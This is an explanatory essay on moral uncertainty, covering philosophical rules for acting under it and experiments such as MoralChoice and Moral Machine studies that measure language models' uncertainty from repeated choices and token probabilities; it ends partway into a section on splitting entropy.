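# Moral Uncertainty in Language Models: What Experiments Measure and Whether Verdicts Follow an Aggregation Rule

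## Moral uncertainty and the rules for acting under it

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about the facts. A person can know exactly what a donation would achieve and still not know whether she is obliged to make it. Catholic theologians debated a version of the problem from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, but modern philosophers have worked on it for only a few decades. They have mostly asked how someone should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is true, and they have proposed several rules. People now also put moral dilemmas to language models, which raises the empirical questions of how uncertain a model is about a contested dilemma and whether the action it recommends matches what any of these rules would yield.

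MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty with two cases about a doctor called Susan. In one, her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. Each condition has a drug that cures it completely but kills anyone who has the other condition. A third drug almost completely cures either condition. Susan is uncertain about a medical fact, and nearly everyone agrees that she should give the third drug.

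In the other case, Susan knows all the medical facts. Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee, are both dying, and Susan has one vial of a drug. Giving Anne all of it would give her 50 units of welfare, giving Charlotte all of it would give her 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, since it produces 49 units instead of 50 if only Anne's welfare counts, and 98 instead of 100 if both count equally. Yet MacAskill and his co-authors think any other choice would be reckless, because each carries a 50 percent risk of a grave wrong. So an option can be sensible even when Susan is certain that it isn't right.

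Some philosophers deny that Susan needs a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, because they think she ought to do whatever the true theory requires, regardless of her doubts. Brian Weatherson adds that if she hedges between theories, she cares about rightness in the abstract when she ought to care about her patients. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a decent person cares about both. They also give an easier case, in which a diner would enjoy risotto and foie gras equally but thinks animals might matter morally. Choosing the foie gras gains her nothing and risks a wrong, so it is hard to see as sensible. Their answer seems right, but the dispute matters less for experiments, since researchers can investigate whether a person or a model follows a rule regardless of whether they ought to.

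### Credence and choiceworthiness

The rules use two quantities, written here in the notation of Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2025). The first is choiceworthiness, t(a), the number a moral theory t assigns to an available action a to represent how strongly it favors that action. The second is credence, c(t), the degree of belief in theory t. Each credence is between 0 and 1, and the credences sum to 1 over the theories being considered.

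Credence can mean one agent's confidence in a moral theory or, in much of the work on machine ethics, the share of a population that endorses it, and measurements of the two can differ. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should change with the situation, so a robot with little time to predict consequences should give less weight to a theory that judges actions by their consequences. If they are right, a credence measured in one scenario may not apply in another.

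Some moral theories only rank options by choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant's ethics this way, with murder worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help, but no fact about how much worse. Other theories also fix the relative size of the gaps between options, but leave the zero point and the unit open. Multiplying all of the numbers in such a theory by ten, or adding five to each, would still represent the same theory.

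### The rules

The expected-choiceworthiness rule picks the action with the highest credence-weighted average:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) · t(a), summed over all theories t.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness extends expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, to moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default wherever theories share a scale. Their main argument is that uncertainty should be handled the same way whether it concerns a biological, mathematical or moral proposition. In Susan's second case, if a unit of human welfare counts the same on both views, splitting the vial scores 73.5 and each alternative scores 50.

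The favorite-theory rule is simpler. It selects the action with the highest t\*(a), where t\* is the theory with the highest credence. Its main attraction is that it never compares one theory's numbers with another's. Its weakness is that the result depends on how theories are counted. Suppose someone has 10 percent credence in egoism and 90 percent in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten variants. Egoism is then her favorite theory, at 10 percent against 9 for each variant, so the rule selects the action egoism ranks highest even if she is 90 percent sure it is wrong. The related favorite-option rule fixes this by adding up the credence of all the theories that permit each action and choosing the action with the largest total. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake.

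Voting rules treat the theories as voters whose votes count in proportion to credence. The credence-weighted majority rule compares actions two at a time:

M(a, b) = the sum of c(t) over the theories with t(a) > t(b).

Action a beats b if M(a, b) is larger than M(b, a), and an action wins if it beats every other action. Sometimes no action does. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager choosing among three candidates for a job. The manager has 30 percent credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30 percent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 percent in one that ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

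The Borda count always yields a result, though it can be a tie:

Borda(a) = Σ c(t) · (number of actions that t ranks below a).

Where a theory has ties, one subtracts the number of actions ranked above a. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda count to majority methods because, under majority methods, raising one's credence in a theory can change the winner to an option that theory ranks lower, which cannot happen under the Borda count. In their example, a military commander uses a common majority method and raises her credence in one theory from 1/16 to 5/20. The winner changes from option D to option B, although that theory ranks D above B.

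The last proposal is the moral parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom that Newberry and Ord (2021) develop in most detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, the delegates bargain, and one does what the parliament decides. The bargaining distinguishes this proposal from the voting rules above. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A group with 60 percent of the seats then still has a reason to compromise with the other 40 percent. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so a fringe option can't win by luck. Others have modeled the bargaining differently, for instance by maximizing a product of the theories' gains, where expected choiceworthiness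 uses a sum. When the decision is about something divisible, like a charity budget, a simpler option is to split it in proportion to credence. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, reports that philanthropists already do this on a large scale.

### One decision, several answers

The rules can disagree even about a small problem. Take three theories, three actions and the following numbers.

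| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Theory 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Theory 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Theory 1 has the most credence and ranks A highest, so the favorite-theory rule picks A. The favorite-option rule also picks A, because A, B and C are each best on exactly one theory and the theories have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

B has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 8 = 37, compared with 2.8 + 7 + 2.5 = 12.3 for C and 4 for A. A single cell of the table, the 100, contributes 35 of B's 37 points.

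C wins under the Borda count. It has one action below it on theories 1 and 2 and two below it on theory 3, so it scores 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.50 = 1.25, while B scores 0.95 and A scores 0.80. C also wins under the majority rule, beating A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35.

A parliament's choice depends on its procedure. In a parliament where the three theories have 40, 35 and 25 delegates, C cannot be displaced if any majority can force a further vote, because no majority prefers another option. Under Newberry and Ord's procedure, A wins, provided that the delegates judge a lottery by its expected value and have only this one decision to bargain over. C takes theory 1's delegates 70 percent of the way from their worst option to their best, and theory 2's delegates only 20 percent. These shares add up to less than 100 percent, so any trade that moved votes from A and B to C would leave one of the two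 groups worse off than a gamble between A and B. No other possible alliance has a trade that benefits both sides either. Everyone therefore votes for their own favorite, and A wins with 40 votes.

So a procedure designed to produce compromise can fail to choose the obvious compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found a similar problem when they trained simple software agents on trolley problems, dilemmas about whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people toward one. They gave each theory a budget of votes to use over a series of decisions. An action that was no theory's first choice could not win, even if it was a good compromise. Newberry and Ord would expect bargaining to go better if several decisions were considered together, because delegates could then give way on the decisions they care little about and insist on the ones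 they care about a lot.

### Comparing theories and rescaling them

The result of expected choiceworthiness in this example depends on using 100 for theory 2 but only 10 for theory 1, and that choice needs a justification. If only the relative gaps within a theory are meaningful, then 10, 2 and 0 represent theory 2 as well as 100, 20 and 0 do. With the smaller numbers, the expected values are 4 for A, 5.5 for B and 6 for C, so the rule picks C even though no one's moral beliefs have changed.

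A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it. There is no obvious way to compare how much is at stake under each theory. Some philosophers have thought that this problem of comparison between theories rules out any method that weighs the stakes across them. Edward Gracely concluded that weighing the importance of an act across theories is meaningless, and that one should follow the theory most likely to be right.

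MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories have no common unit, but reply that others do. Susan's two views, for example, agree about the value of human welfare and disagree only about whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts, so both use the same scale. For theories with no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling each theory's values before adding them, and for theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda count. The best-known defenders of expected choiceworthiness therefore recommend its plain form only for some decisions, and a test that applies it to every decision doesn't test their position.

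Rescaling of this kind goes by the name of normalization. The simplest version sets each theory's worst option to 0 and its best to 1:

t′(a) = (t(a) − lowest value on t) / (highest value on t − lowest value on t).

In the example, rescaling changes theory 1's scores for A, B and C to 1, 0 and 0.7, theory 2's to 0, 1 and 0.2, and theory 3's to 0, 0.8 and 1. The expected values become 0.40 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.60 for C, so the expected-choiceworthiness rule now picks C instead of B.

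| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite theory (value on theory 1) | 10 | 0 | 7 | A |
| Expected choiceworthiness, original values | 4 | 37 | 12.3 | B |
| Borda count | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.25 | C |
| Expected choiceworthiness, values rescaled to 0–1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | C |

Normalization is meant to ensure what Ecoffet and Lehman call proportional say, which means that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the units used for its values. They and MacAskill and colleagues favor a different version, which subtracts a theory's average value and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. In the example, this gives C 0.20, B 0.06 and A −0.26. The two methods agree here but can disagree in other cases. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) uses 0–1 normalization with little comment. It proposes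 a parliament with language models as delegates, in which each delegate scores every answer from 0 to 1 and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Despite the name, that last step is expected choiceworthiness on a normalized scale.

Normalization can let an option that nobody would choose change which action the rule selects. A fourth action, D, worth −10 on theory 1 and 0 on the other two, would be worst or tied for worst on every theory. But adding it to the example doubles the range of theory 1, which moves B from 0 to 0.5 on that theory and C from 0.7 to 0.85. The expected values become 0.75 for B and 0.66 for C, so the rule selects B instead of C. The usual remedy is to fix each theory's scale once, over a broad range of decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman do this by averaging the spread over all the situations that their agent can meet. For a person, or for a model that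 answers questions about anything, it is much less clear which decisions to include.

### Fanaticism

Theory 2 has 35 percent of the credence, so it may seem fair that it sometimes decides the outcome. If its credence shrinks and the other two theories gain the difference in proportion to their own credences, B still ranks first on the original values until theory 2 is down to about 6 percent. Multiplying theory 2's values by a hundred lowers that threshold to about 0.06 percent. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very little credence decides the outcome because its values are so large.

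Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate fanaticism with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The right room holds one collapsed person, and the left room has a 50 percent chance of holding four residents. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.99, assigns −1 to entering the left room and −2 to entering the right. A duty-based theory, with credence 0.01, assigns −10,000 and −1,000, because it treats leaving a person in plain danger as a near-absolute wrong. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a robot that maximizes it enters the right room, even though the theory with 99 percent of the credence favors the left. The paper also defines degrees of fanaticism formally and proves that expected choiceworthiness has the highest degree.

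One reply is to normalize every theory's values to run from 0 to 1, so that a theory with 1 percent credence can contribute at most 0.01 to any score. Szabo and colleagues reject this because they think the large numbers may carry real information. In their view, more really is at stake under a theory on which torture is wrong whatever the consequences. They would keep the numbers and replace the average. One of their proposals is to choose the action with the highest credence-weighted median, the value with half of the credence on either side of it. In the three-theory example, the medians without rescaling are 10 for C, 8 for B and 0 for A, so C wins.

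The median can also ignore high stakes. If theory 2's value for B rises from 100 to a million, the result stays the same, although the choice is now momentous according to a theory with 35 percent credence. Susan's case was supposed to show that such stakes matter. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament has a different problem. It can favor A over B, B over C and C over A when the choices are taken separately. They cite Nick Beckstead's result, proved for factual uncertainty, that any approach must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, excessively timid, or inconsistent across choices in this circular way. If the result carries over to moral uncertainty, as they think it does, avoiding fanaticism means accepting one of the other two problems.

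To test whether a language model follows any of these rules, an experiment would have to measure three things: the model's credences in the competing theories, the choiceworthiness of each action under each theory, and the model's verdicts, meaning the actions it chooses or recommends in the same dilemmas. The choiceworthiness measurements would need either a scale that allows comparison or a statement that they only rank the actions.

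## The MoralChoice survey: reading uncertainty from repeated choices

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, collected verdicts on a large scale, but not credences or choiceworthiness. Their survey, MoralChoice, gives a language model short moral scenarios, asks it to choose between two actions, and repeats each question 30 or 60 times. The more the choices vary, the more uncertain they take the model to be. The 28 models they surveyed in May and June 2023 are long out of date, but other researchers still use the scenarios and the statistics.

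### Scenarios and question forms

MoralChoice bases its scenarios on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Five forbid harm: killing, causing pain, disabling someone, and depriving someone of freedom or pleasure. The other five protect trust by forbidding deception and cheating and by requiring people to keep their promises, obey the law, and do their duty.

For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 generated 1,142 scenarios in which one action follows a rule and the other breaks it and is obviously worse. In one scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian crossing the street can either slow down or accelerate and hit them. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent cases. Three paid annotators then judged whether the first action was clearly preferable in each remaining scenario, and the researchers kept the 687 where a majority said it was. All three annotators agreed about 90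 percent of the time.

In the high-ambiguity set, neither action is meant to be clearly preferable. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten per rule, and showed them five at a time to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as examples to imitate. The model generated 2,000 scenarios, and after a manual review the final set had 680. In one, your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and you can either help her die, as she asks, or refuse.

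The two sets total 1,367 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 1,767, and Scherrer and colleagues kept that figure in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The extra 400 is probably due to a mistyped digit. The research organization FAR AI gives the total as about 1,400 in its summary, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024). *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the scenarios to measure how similarly two models choose, gives it as 1,367.

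The 28 models, 12 of them open-source, came from seven developers. They ranged in size from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Two of the models, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, had also generated most of the survey questions.

The researchers put each scenario to the model in three templates. They asked it to answer with a letter (A/B), copy out the option it preferred (Repeat), or say yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other (Compare). They presented the two actions in both orders, which gave six question forms. For each form, they drew ten answers for high-ambiguity scenarios and five for low-ambiguity ones, each in a fresh conversation. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1 so that they sampled from the model's own probabilities.

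### From answers to entropy

For a given question form z, the action likelihood p(a | z) is the total probability of all the answers that express a choice of action a. The letter and the full text of the action both count. Many commercial models didn't reveal their probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the action likelihood as the share of sampled answers that chose a. The marginal action likelihood is the average over the six question forms:

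p̄(a) = (1/6) Σ p(a | z), summed over the forms z.

Entropy then measures how spread out the choices are:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a), summed over the two actions.

The entropy for a single question form is the action entropy, and the entropy of p̄ is the marginal action entropy. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it equates an entropy of 0.7 with a split of about 80/20. This is only correct in base 2, because the entropy of two options can't exceed 0.693 with natural logarithms.

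The remaining two measures show where the spread comes from. The average form-specific entropy is the mean of the six action entropies. Question-form consistency compares each form's likelihoods with the average:

Consistency = 1 − (1/6) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄), summed over the forms z,

where KL(p_z ‖ p̄) = Σ p(a | z) · log₂ [p(a | z) / p̄(a)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

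Take an invented scenario. You promised to help a friend move house this morning, and a neighbor now needs a lift to a job interview. You can keep the promise or drive the neighbor. Out of ten answers to each form, a model keeps the promise this many times:

| Template | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | 10 | 9 |
| Repeat | 9 | 8 |
| Compare | 8 | 4 |

The marginal action likelihood of keeping the promise is 48/60 = 0.80, and the marginal action entropy is 0.72 bits. The six action entropies are 0, 0.47, 0.47, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.97, which average 0.56. The mean divergence is 0.16, so the consistency is 0.84.

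Under these definitions, marginal action entropy always equals the average form-specific entropy plus the inconsistency (1 minus the consistency), which is why 0.56 and 0.16 add up to 0.72. In the example, a little under a quarter of the measured uncertainty comes from differences between question forms, and more than half of that comes from the reversed Compare question alone.

The small samples distort this slightly. The entropy computed from ten tosses of a fair coin averages 0.92 bits instead of 1, and with five tosses it averages 0.83. Most of the missing entropy is counted as inconsistency, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the question form at all would still appear slightly sensitive to it.

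### What the models chose

In low-ambiguity scenarios, most models put a high probability on the commonsense action. Six of the smallest models did not, and the two extra measures show different causes. Three small OpenAI models gave firm answers that changed with the template or the order of the options. The small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, answered consistently across question forms but were uncertain in each one. Some larger models also made odd choices, mostly in sports and games. At least seven of the 28 strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball, dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

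Most models had high marginal action entropy in the high-ambiguity scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues had expected this because the scenarios are hard to decide. Seven models were more decisive: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude models, and Google's PaLM 2 and largest Flan-T5. Their marginal action entropy averaged 0.7, about the entropy of an 80/20 split. Individual scenarios could have split differently, since a model that chose 50/50 in 70 percent of them and always chose the same action in each of the rest would have the same average.

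The researchers also checked whether the decisive models, those that met their thresholds for both consistency and certainty, agreed with one another. They correlated these models' marginal action likelihoods across the high-ambiguity scenarios. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models had pairwise correlations of at least 0.75. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster of open-source models and two commercial ones from AI21 Labs. All four favored continuing a revolution against an oppressive regime despite the expected deaths, and all four refused to assist in the mother's suicide. They also favored taking medicine from a pharmacy against the authorities' orders to treat refugees, so they didn't always follow the stated rule. GPT-4 differed from the other three on whether to force a sick sister to take her medicine.

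Correlations that high mean the choices can't be pure noise, because independent noise in two models would not shift their choices toward the same actions in the same scenarios.

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the agreement comes from preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly. They think this training gave the models preferences that carried over to ambiguous scenarios. The clusters fit this explanation reasonably well, since the open-source models in the second cluster had received only instruction training on academic datasets. But the commercial models also tended to be larger, and Google had not disclosed whether PaLM 2 received preference training. The largest Flan-T5 does not fit the hypothesis well, because it was among the decisive models despite having no preference training. A proper test would compare the same model before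 and after preference training, and the survey includes no such pair.

### Does a split show moral uncertainty?

These results show how models behave, but quite different decision processes can produce the same spread of choices, so the results do not by themselves show that models are unsure in the right places. *Language Model Moral Competence*, by the research group MINT, cites them among findings that suggest moral competence if taken at face value, and describes most models as "appropriately" expressing uncertainty in ambiguous scenarios.

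Suppose a model chooses action 1 about 80 percent of the time. It might have a credence of 0.8 in theories that favor action 1, and each time pick a theory at random in proportion to credence and follow it. The split would then equal the model's credences. This is the reading under which entropy measures moral uncertainty. The delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament expect a similar lottery.

Alternatively, the model might maximize expected choiceworthiness with some noise. A common way to write this is

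P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[EC(action 1) − EC(action 2)] / τ)),

where τ sets the amount of noise. The probability is 80 percent whenever the gap in expected choiceworthiness is about 1.39 times τ. Equal credences in two theories can produce such a gap if one theory has more at stake. So can a credence of 1 in a single theory that only slightly prefers action 1, in which case the model has no moral uncertainty at all and still splits 80/20.

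A third possibility is that the model answers every question form firmly but gives the opposite answer on one form in six, which produces an 83/17 split.

| Process | Split | Marginal action entropy | Average form-specific entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of theory by credence | 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Noisy maximizing of expected choiceworthiness | 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
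| Firm answers, one form reversed | 83/17 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |

With enough samples, the survey's measures easily identify the reversed form. But even with more samples of the same question, they can't distinguish choosing a theory at random from noisy maximizing, because the two rows are the same in every column.

Changing the stakes could help distinguish a model that picks a moral theory at random from one that noisily maximizes expected choiceworthiness. Suppose a model must choose whether to kill a kidnapper to save hostages, and the number of hostages rises from three to three hundred. If every theory still ranks the actions as before and the model's credences don't change, a model that picks theories at random will choose to kill as often as before. Under noisy maximizing, the extra hostages raise the expected choiceworthiness of killing, so the model should choose it more often. MoralChoice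 has only one version of each scenario, so its data don't allow this comparison.

Even the separation the survey can make is weaker in practice than in the table. Scherrer and colleagues count a model as consistent if its consistency is at least 0.6, and as certain if its average form-specific entropy is below 0.7. If a model's average marginal action entropy is 0.7, differences between question forms could therefore account for up to 0.4 of it, more than half, and the model would still count as consistent. They report that most of the 28 models were certain by this standard, and that these divided into a consistent group and an inconsistent one. In the inconsistent group, at least 0.4 bits of each model's measured uncertainty came from the form of the question. In the extreme case, a model that always picked whichever action came first would have a marginal action entropy of 1 bit, the maximum,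 regardless of the scenario.

The split between answers also depends on the sampling temperature. For single-token answers, such as A or B, a split of 80/20 at temperature 1 becomes about 94/6 at temperature 0.5 and 67/33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model gives the same answer every time. Adjusting the temperature changes the split without changing the model's moral credences.

Low entropy is as poor a guide to moral certainty as high entropy is to moral uncertainty, because a morally uncertain agent can choose the same action every time. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two dying patients, is split evenly over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness without noise, she always divides the vial, so her choices have zero entropy. Someone who follows the favorite-theory rule also has zero entropy, even if their credences in two theories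 are 51 and 49 percent.

Having only two actions per scenario also makes the rules harder to compare. 0–1 normalization gives 1 to the action a theory prefers and 0 to the other, so each action's normalized expected choiceworthiness is the total credence of the theories that favor it. Leaving ties aside, the Borda count, the majority rule and the favorite-option rule all compare these totals too. Only the favorite-theory rule and plain expected choiceworthiness can recommend something different. Susan's compromise couldn't appear in MoralChoice either, since it needs a third action.

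### Refusals and the label "high ambiguity"

Some models refused to answer, so Scherrer and colleagues added an instruction that limited them to the permitted answers and forbade openings such as "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". A model that would otherwise have declined or asked for more information had to pick an action, so its choices may not match what it would tell a user.

Models still refused some questions in the high-ambiguity set, most often three small models, GPT-3.5-turbo and PaLM 2. The researchers excluded invalid answers, and if a model gave no valid answer to a question form, they set its action likelihood for that form to 0.5. A model that refuses every form of a question therefore has a marginal action entropy of 1 bit and perfect consistency, the same as a model that picks each action half the time on every form. Partial refusal is harder to detect. If a model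 always chooses action 1 on four forms and refuses both orders of the Compare template, its marginal action likelihood is 0.83 and its consistency is 0.68. The survey's thresholds classify it as consistent and certain, although its likelihood is below 1 only because it refused two forms.

Excluding invalid answers can also make a model look certain. If it refuses nine times out of ten and chooses action 1 once, the single valid answer makes the action likelihood 1, so the model is scored as having no uncertainty. Ten refusals would have been scored as maximal uncertainty. The paper reports refusal rates for each model, which helps, but these rates don't show which scenarios' entropies depend on this coding.

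The label "high ambiguity" also has weaknesses. The researchers themselves judged that neither action was clearly better in the high-ambiguity scenarios. They asked annotators whether one action was clearly preferable only for the low-ambiguity set, and for the high-ambiguity set annotators just identified which of Gert's rules each action broke. Some of these scenarios don't look very ambiguous. In one, your employer is illegally using banned pesticides, and you can expose this or stay silent. In another, you can write your final paper yourself or buy it from a friend.

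Later papers that use the set describe its ambiguity in incompatible ways. *MoralReason* (2025), which uses the scenarios as training data, attributes the ambiguity to annotators disagreeing about the better action, although Scherrer and colleagues don't report asking annotators which action was better. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which places irrelevant text before the scenarios, describes them as dilemmas in which both actions break some moral rule. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a study of human judgments, describes them as scenarios in which an action's moral status depends on context.

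Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tabulated the annotators' labels for the rule behind each scenario. Only the second action broke the rule in 535 of the 680 scenarios, and both actions broke it in 29. This follows from the original design, in which text-davinci-003 was instructed to write a first action that obeys the rule, a second that breaks it, and a detail that makes breaking it more tempting. The first action may still break another rule, but a model could settle most of the "ambiguous" scenarios by following the rule behind each one, without weighing it against other considerations.

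Limited evidence suggests that people find these scenarios hard. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, on 20 of them. In 60 percent of those 20, between 30 and 70 percent of respondents chose the rule-breaking action. But people can disagree with each other even when each of them is certain, and the survey covered only a small part of the set.

### Reruns on newer models

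Sauter and Schirmer also ran the most substantial repeat of the survey, on 22 models accessed in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the three templates, two orders, ten samples per form, temperature of 1 and 0.5 coding. For the main results, they switched off the newer models' reasoning modes, but enabling reasoning in a separate check made little difference.

Decisive models were the exception in 2023 but had become the norm among newer releases by late 2025. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below one half, and for several of the newest it was below a quarter. Llama-2-7B, an older model, had probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75 in many scenarios, while the distributions for the newer GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-70B peaked sharply near 0 and 1. On a subset of 108 scenarios, the probabilities for closed-source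 models fell between 0.4 and 0.6 about 6 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for open-source models.

Differences in scenarios, methods and models limit the comparison with 2023. Sauter and Schirmer kept only 302 scenarios, each with exactly one action that broke the target rule, and reworded some of them. The selection removed cases in which both actions break the rule, where following the rule gives no answer. They used a language model to classify unclear responses, whereas the original survey used fixed matching rules, and they tested none of the 28 original models. The trend within their own results is more convincing, because older and newer models answered the same 302 scenarios under the same conditions.

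They attribute the decisiveness to preference training, which they think probably penalizes noncommittal answers. The 2023 explanation was similar. If they are right, the sharper peaks may reflect raters' preferences more than a change in how the models weigh moral considerations. Either way, the peaks don't show that the newer models are more certain about morality, because a model that applies a fixed rule to divided credences would produce the same peaks.

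The human survey gives another reason not to rely on entropy alone. Llama-2-7B and an early Mistral model split nearly evenly about as often as people did. But when Sauter and Schirmer sorted scenarios by whether the rule-breaking action was preferred, rejected or chosen about half the time, these models matched the human result in only 30 to 35 percent of cases. The researchers attribute the models' indecision to random noise. GPT-4o-mini, though more decisive than people, matched the human result in 65 percent of cases.

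The study's main purpose was to change the scenarios in morally relevant ways. One version added the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. Most models became about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were highly decisive on the original scenarios but often reversed their choices when the consequences or emotional content changed.

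Adding consequences to a scenario comes close to the test with three or three hundred hostages. Noisy maximizing of expected choiceworthiness predicts a shift like the one Sauter and Schirmer found, while a random choice of theory with fixed credences and rankings does not. But in the actual hostage scenario, the added information is that killing the gang's leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. That could change how some theory ranks the two actions. It could also lead the model to give more weight to theories that focus on consequences, which would fit Szabo and Modgil's view that credences should respond to the situation. Either change would also shift the split between the two actions if the model chose a theory at random. The result therefore favors noisy maximizing only slightly, and a clean test would have to vary only the amount at stake.

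Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, included 200 MoralChoice scenarios, drawn from both sets, in a pool of 300 contested questions. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took a model's most common answer as its stance. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded every one on which any model changed its stance, which left 145. If the models changed stance independently and equally often, each did so on about 17 percent of the questions. A model could change stance because its answers are firm but depend on the wording, or because it is so evenly split that its most common answer changes by chance.

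## Moral Machine dilemmas: reading uncertainty from token probabilities

Scherrer and colleagues had to estimate most models' action likelihoods by asking each question many times. Anyone running an open model can instead read the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, did this for 32 open models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. They also split each model's entropy into two parts and tested whether disturbing the models as they ran brought their choices closer to people's.

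The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone has to die. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions collected through the site from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas vary nine factors: whether the potential victims are human, how many there are, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. The description always states who will die under each option, so there is no factual uncertainty.

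In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the website's pictures into text, and Kwon and colleagues used his format. In one of their dilemmas, the car either continues and kills two girls, a boy and two women (Case 1), or swerves and kills four elderly women and an elderly man (Case 2). To measure uncertainty, they generated 1,000 dilemmas for each of the nine factors, which they call moral dimensions. They used another 10,000 dilemmas, which mixed the factors, to compare the models with people.

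### From two tokens to a confidence score

For the 9,000 single-dimension dilemmas, the researchers started the model's answer with the word "Case" and looked at the scores for the next token. If l₁ and l₂ are the model's raw scores for "1" and "2", the probability of choosing Case 1 is

p₁ = exp(l₁) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)).

This formula ignores every other token, but "1" and "2" together had 98.4 percent of the probability on average. The method also avoids the sampling error that distorted MoralChoice's entropies.

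Confidence is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred case. It is 0 for a 50/50 split, 0.36 for 80/20 and 0.96 for 99/1. Confidence and entropy both depend only on p, so they rank dilemmas identically. Neither measures the model's credences, for the same reasons as in MoralChoice.

Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most of Google's Gemma models were very confident on every dimension, while Meta's Llama models were much less so. People's preferences depend more on the dimension. They strongly favor saving more lives but have only a weak preference between swerving and staying on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both.

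If confidence reflected moral uncertainty, it should depend on what the dilemma is about. It depends mostly on the model, which suggests that some models have more sharply peaked probabilities than others in general. Running the same models on two-option questions with no moral content would test this, but Kwon and colleagues don't report doing so.

Averaging over a dimension may also hide useful differences. Awad and colleagues separately report how strongly people prefer the larger group when it has one, two, three or four extra lives. The same breakdown for models would closely resemble the hostage test from the previous section, with extra lives in place of extra hostages.

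### Splitting the entropy

Let X be the scenario, Y the model's answer and H the entropy of a two-way split. Kwon and colleagues define three quantities over a set of scenarios:

Total entropy = H(average of p₁ over the scenarios)

Conditional entropy = average of H(p₁) over the scenarios

Mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy

MoralChoice used the same arithmetic to separate the average entropy within question forms from inconsistency between them. Scherrer and colleagues averaged over six ways of asking about one scenario, where any variation is a flaw. Here, however, the average is over a thousand different scenarios, and a model's answers should vary with who will die.

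Three invented models show how the quantities behave.

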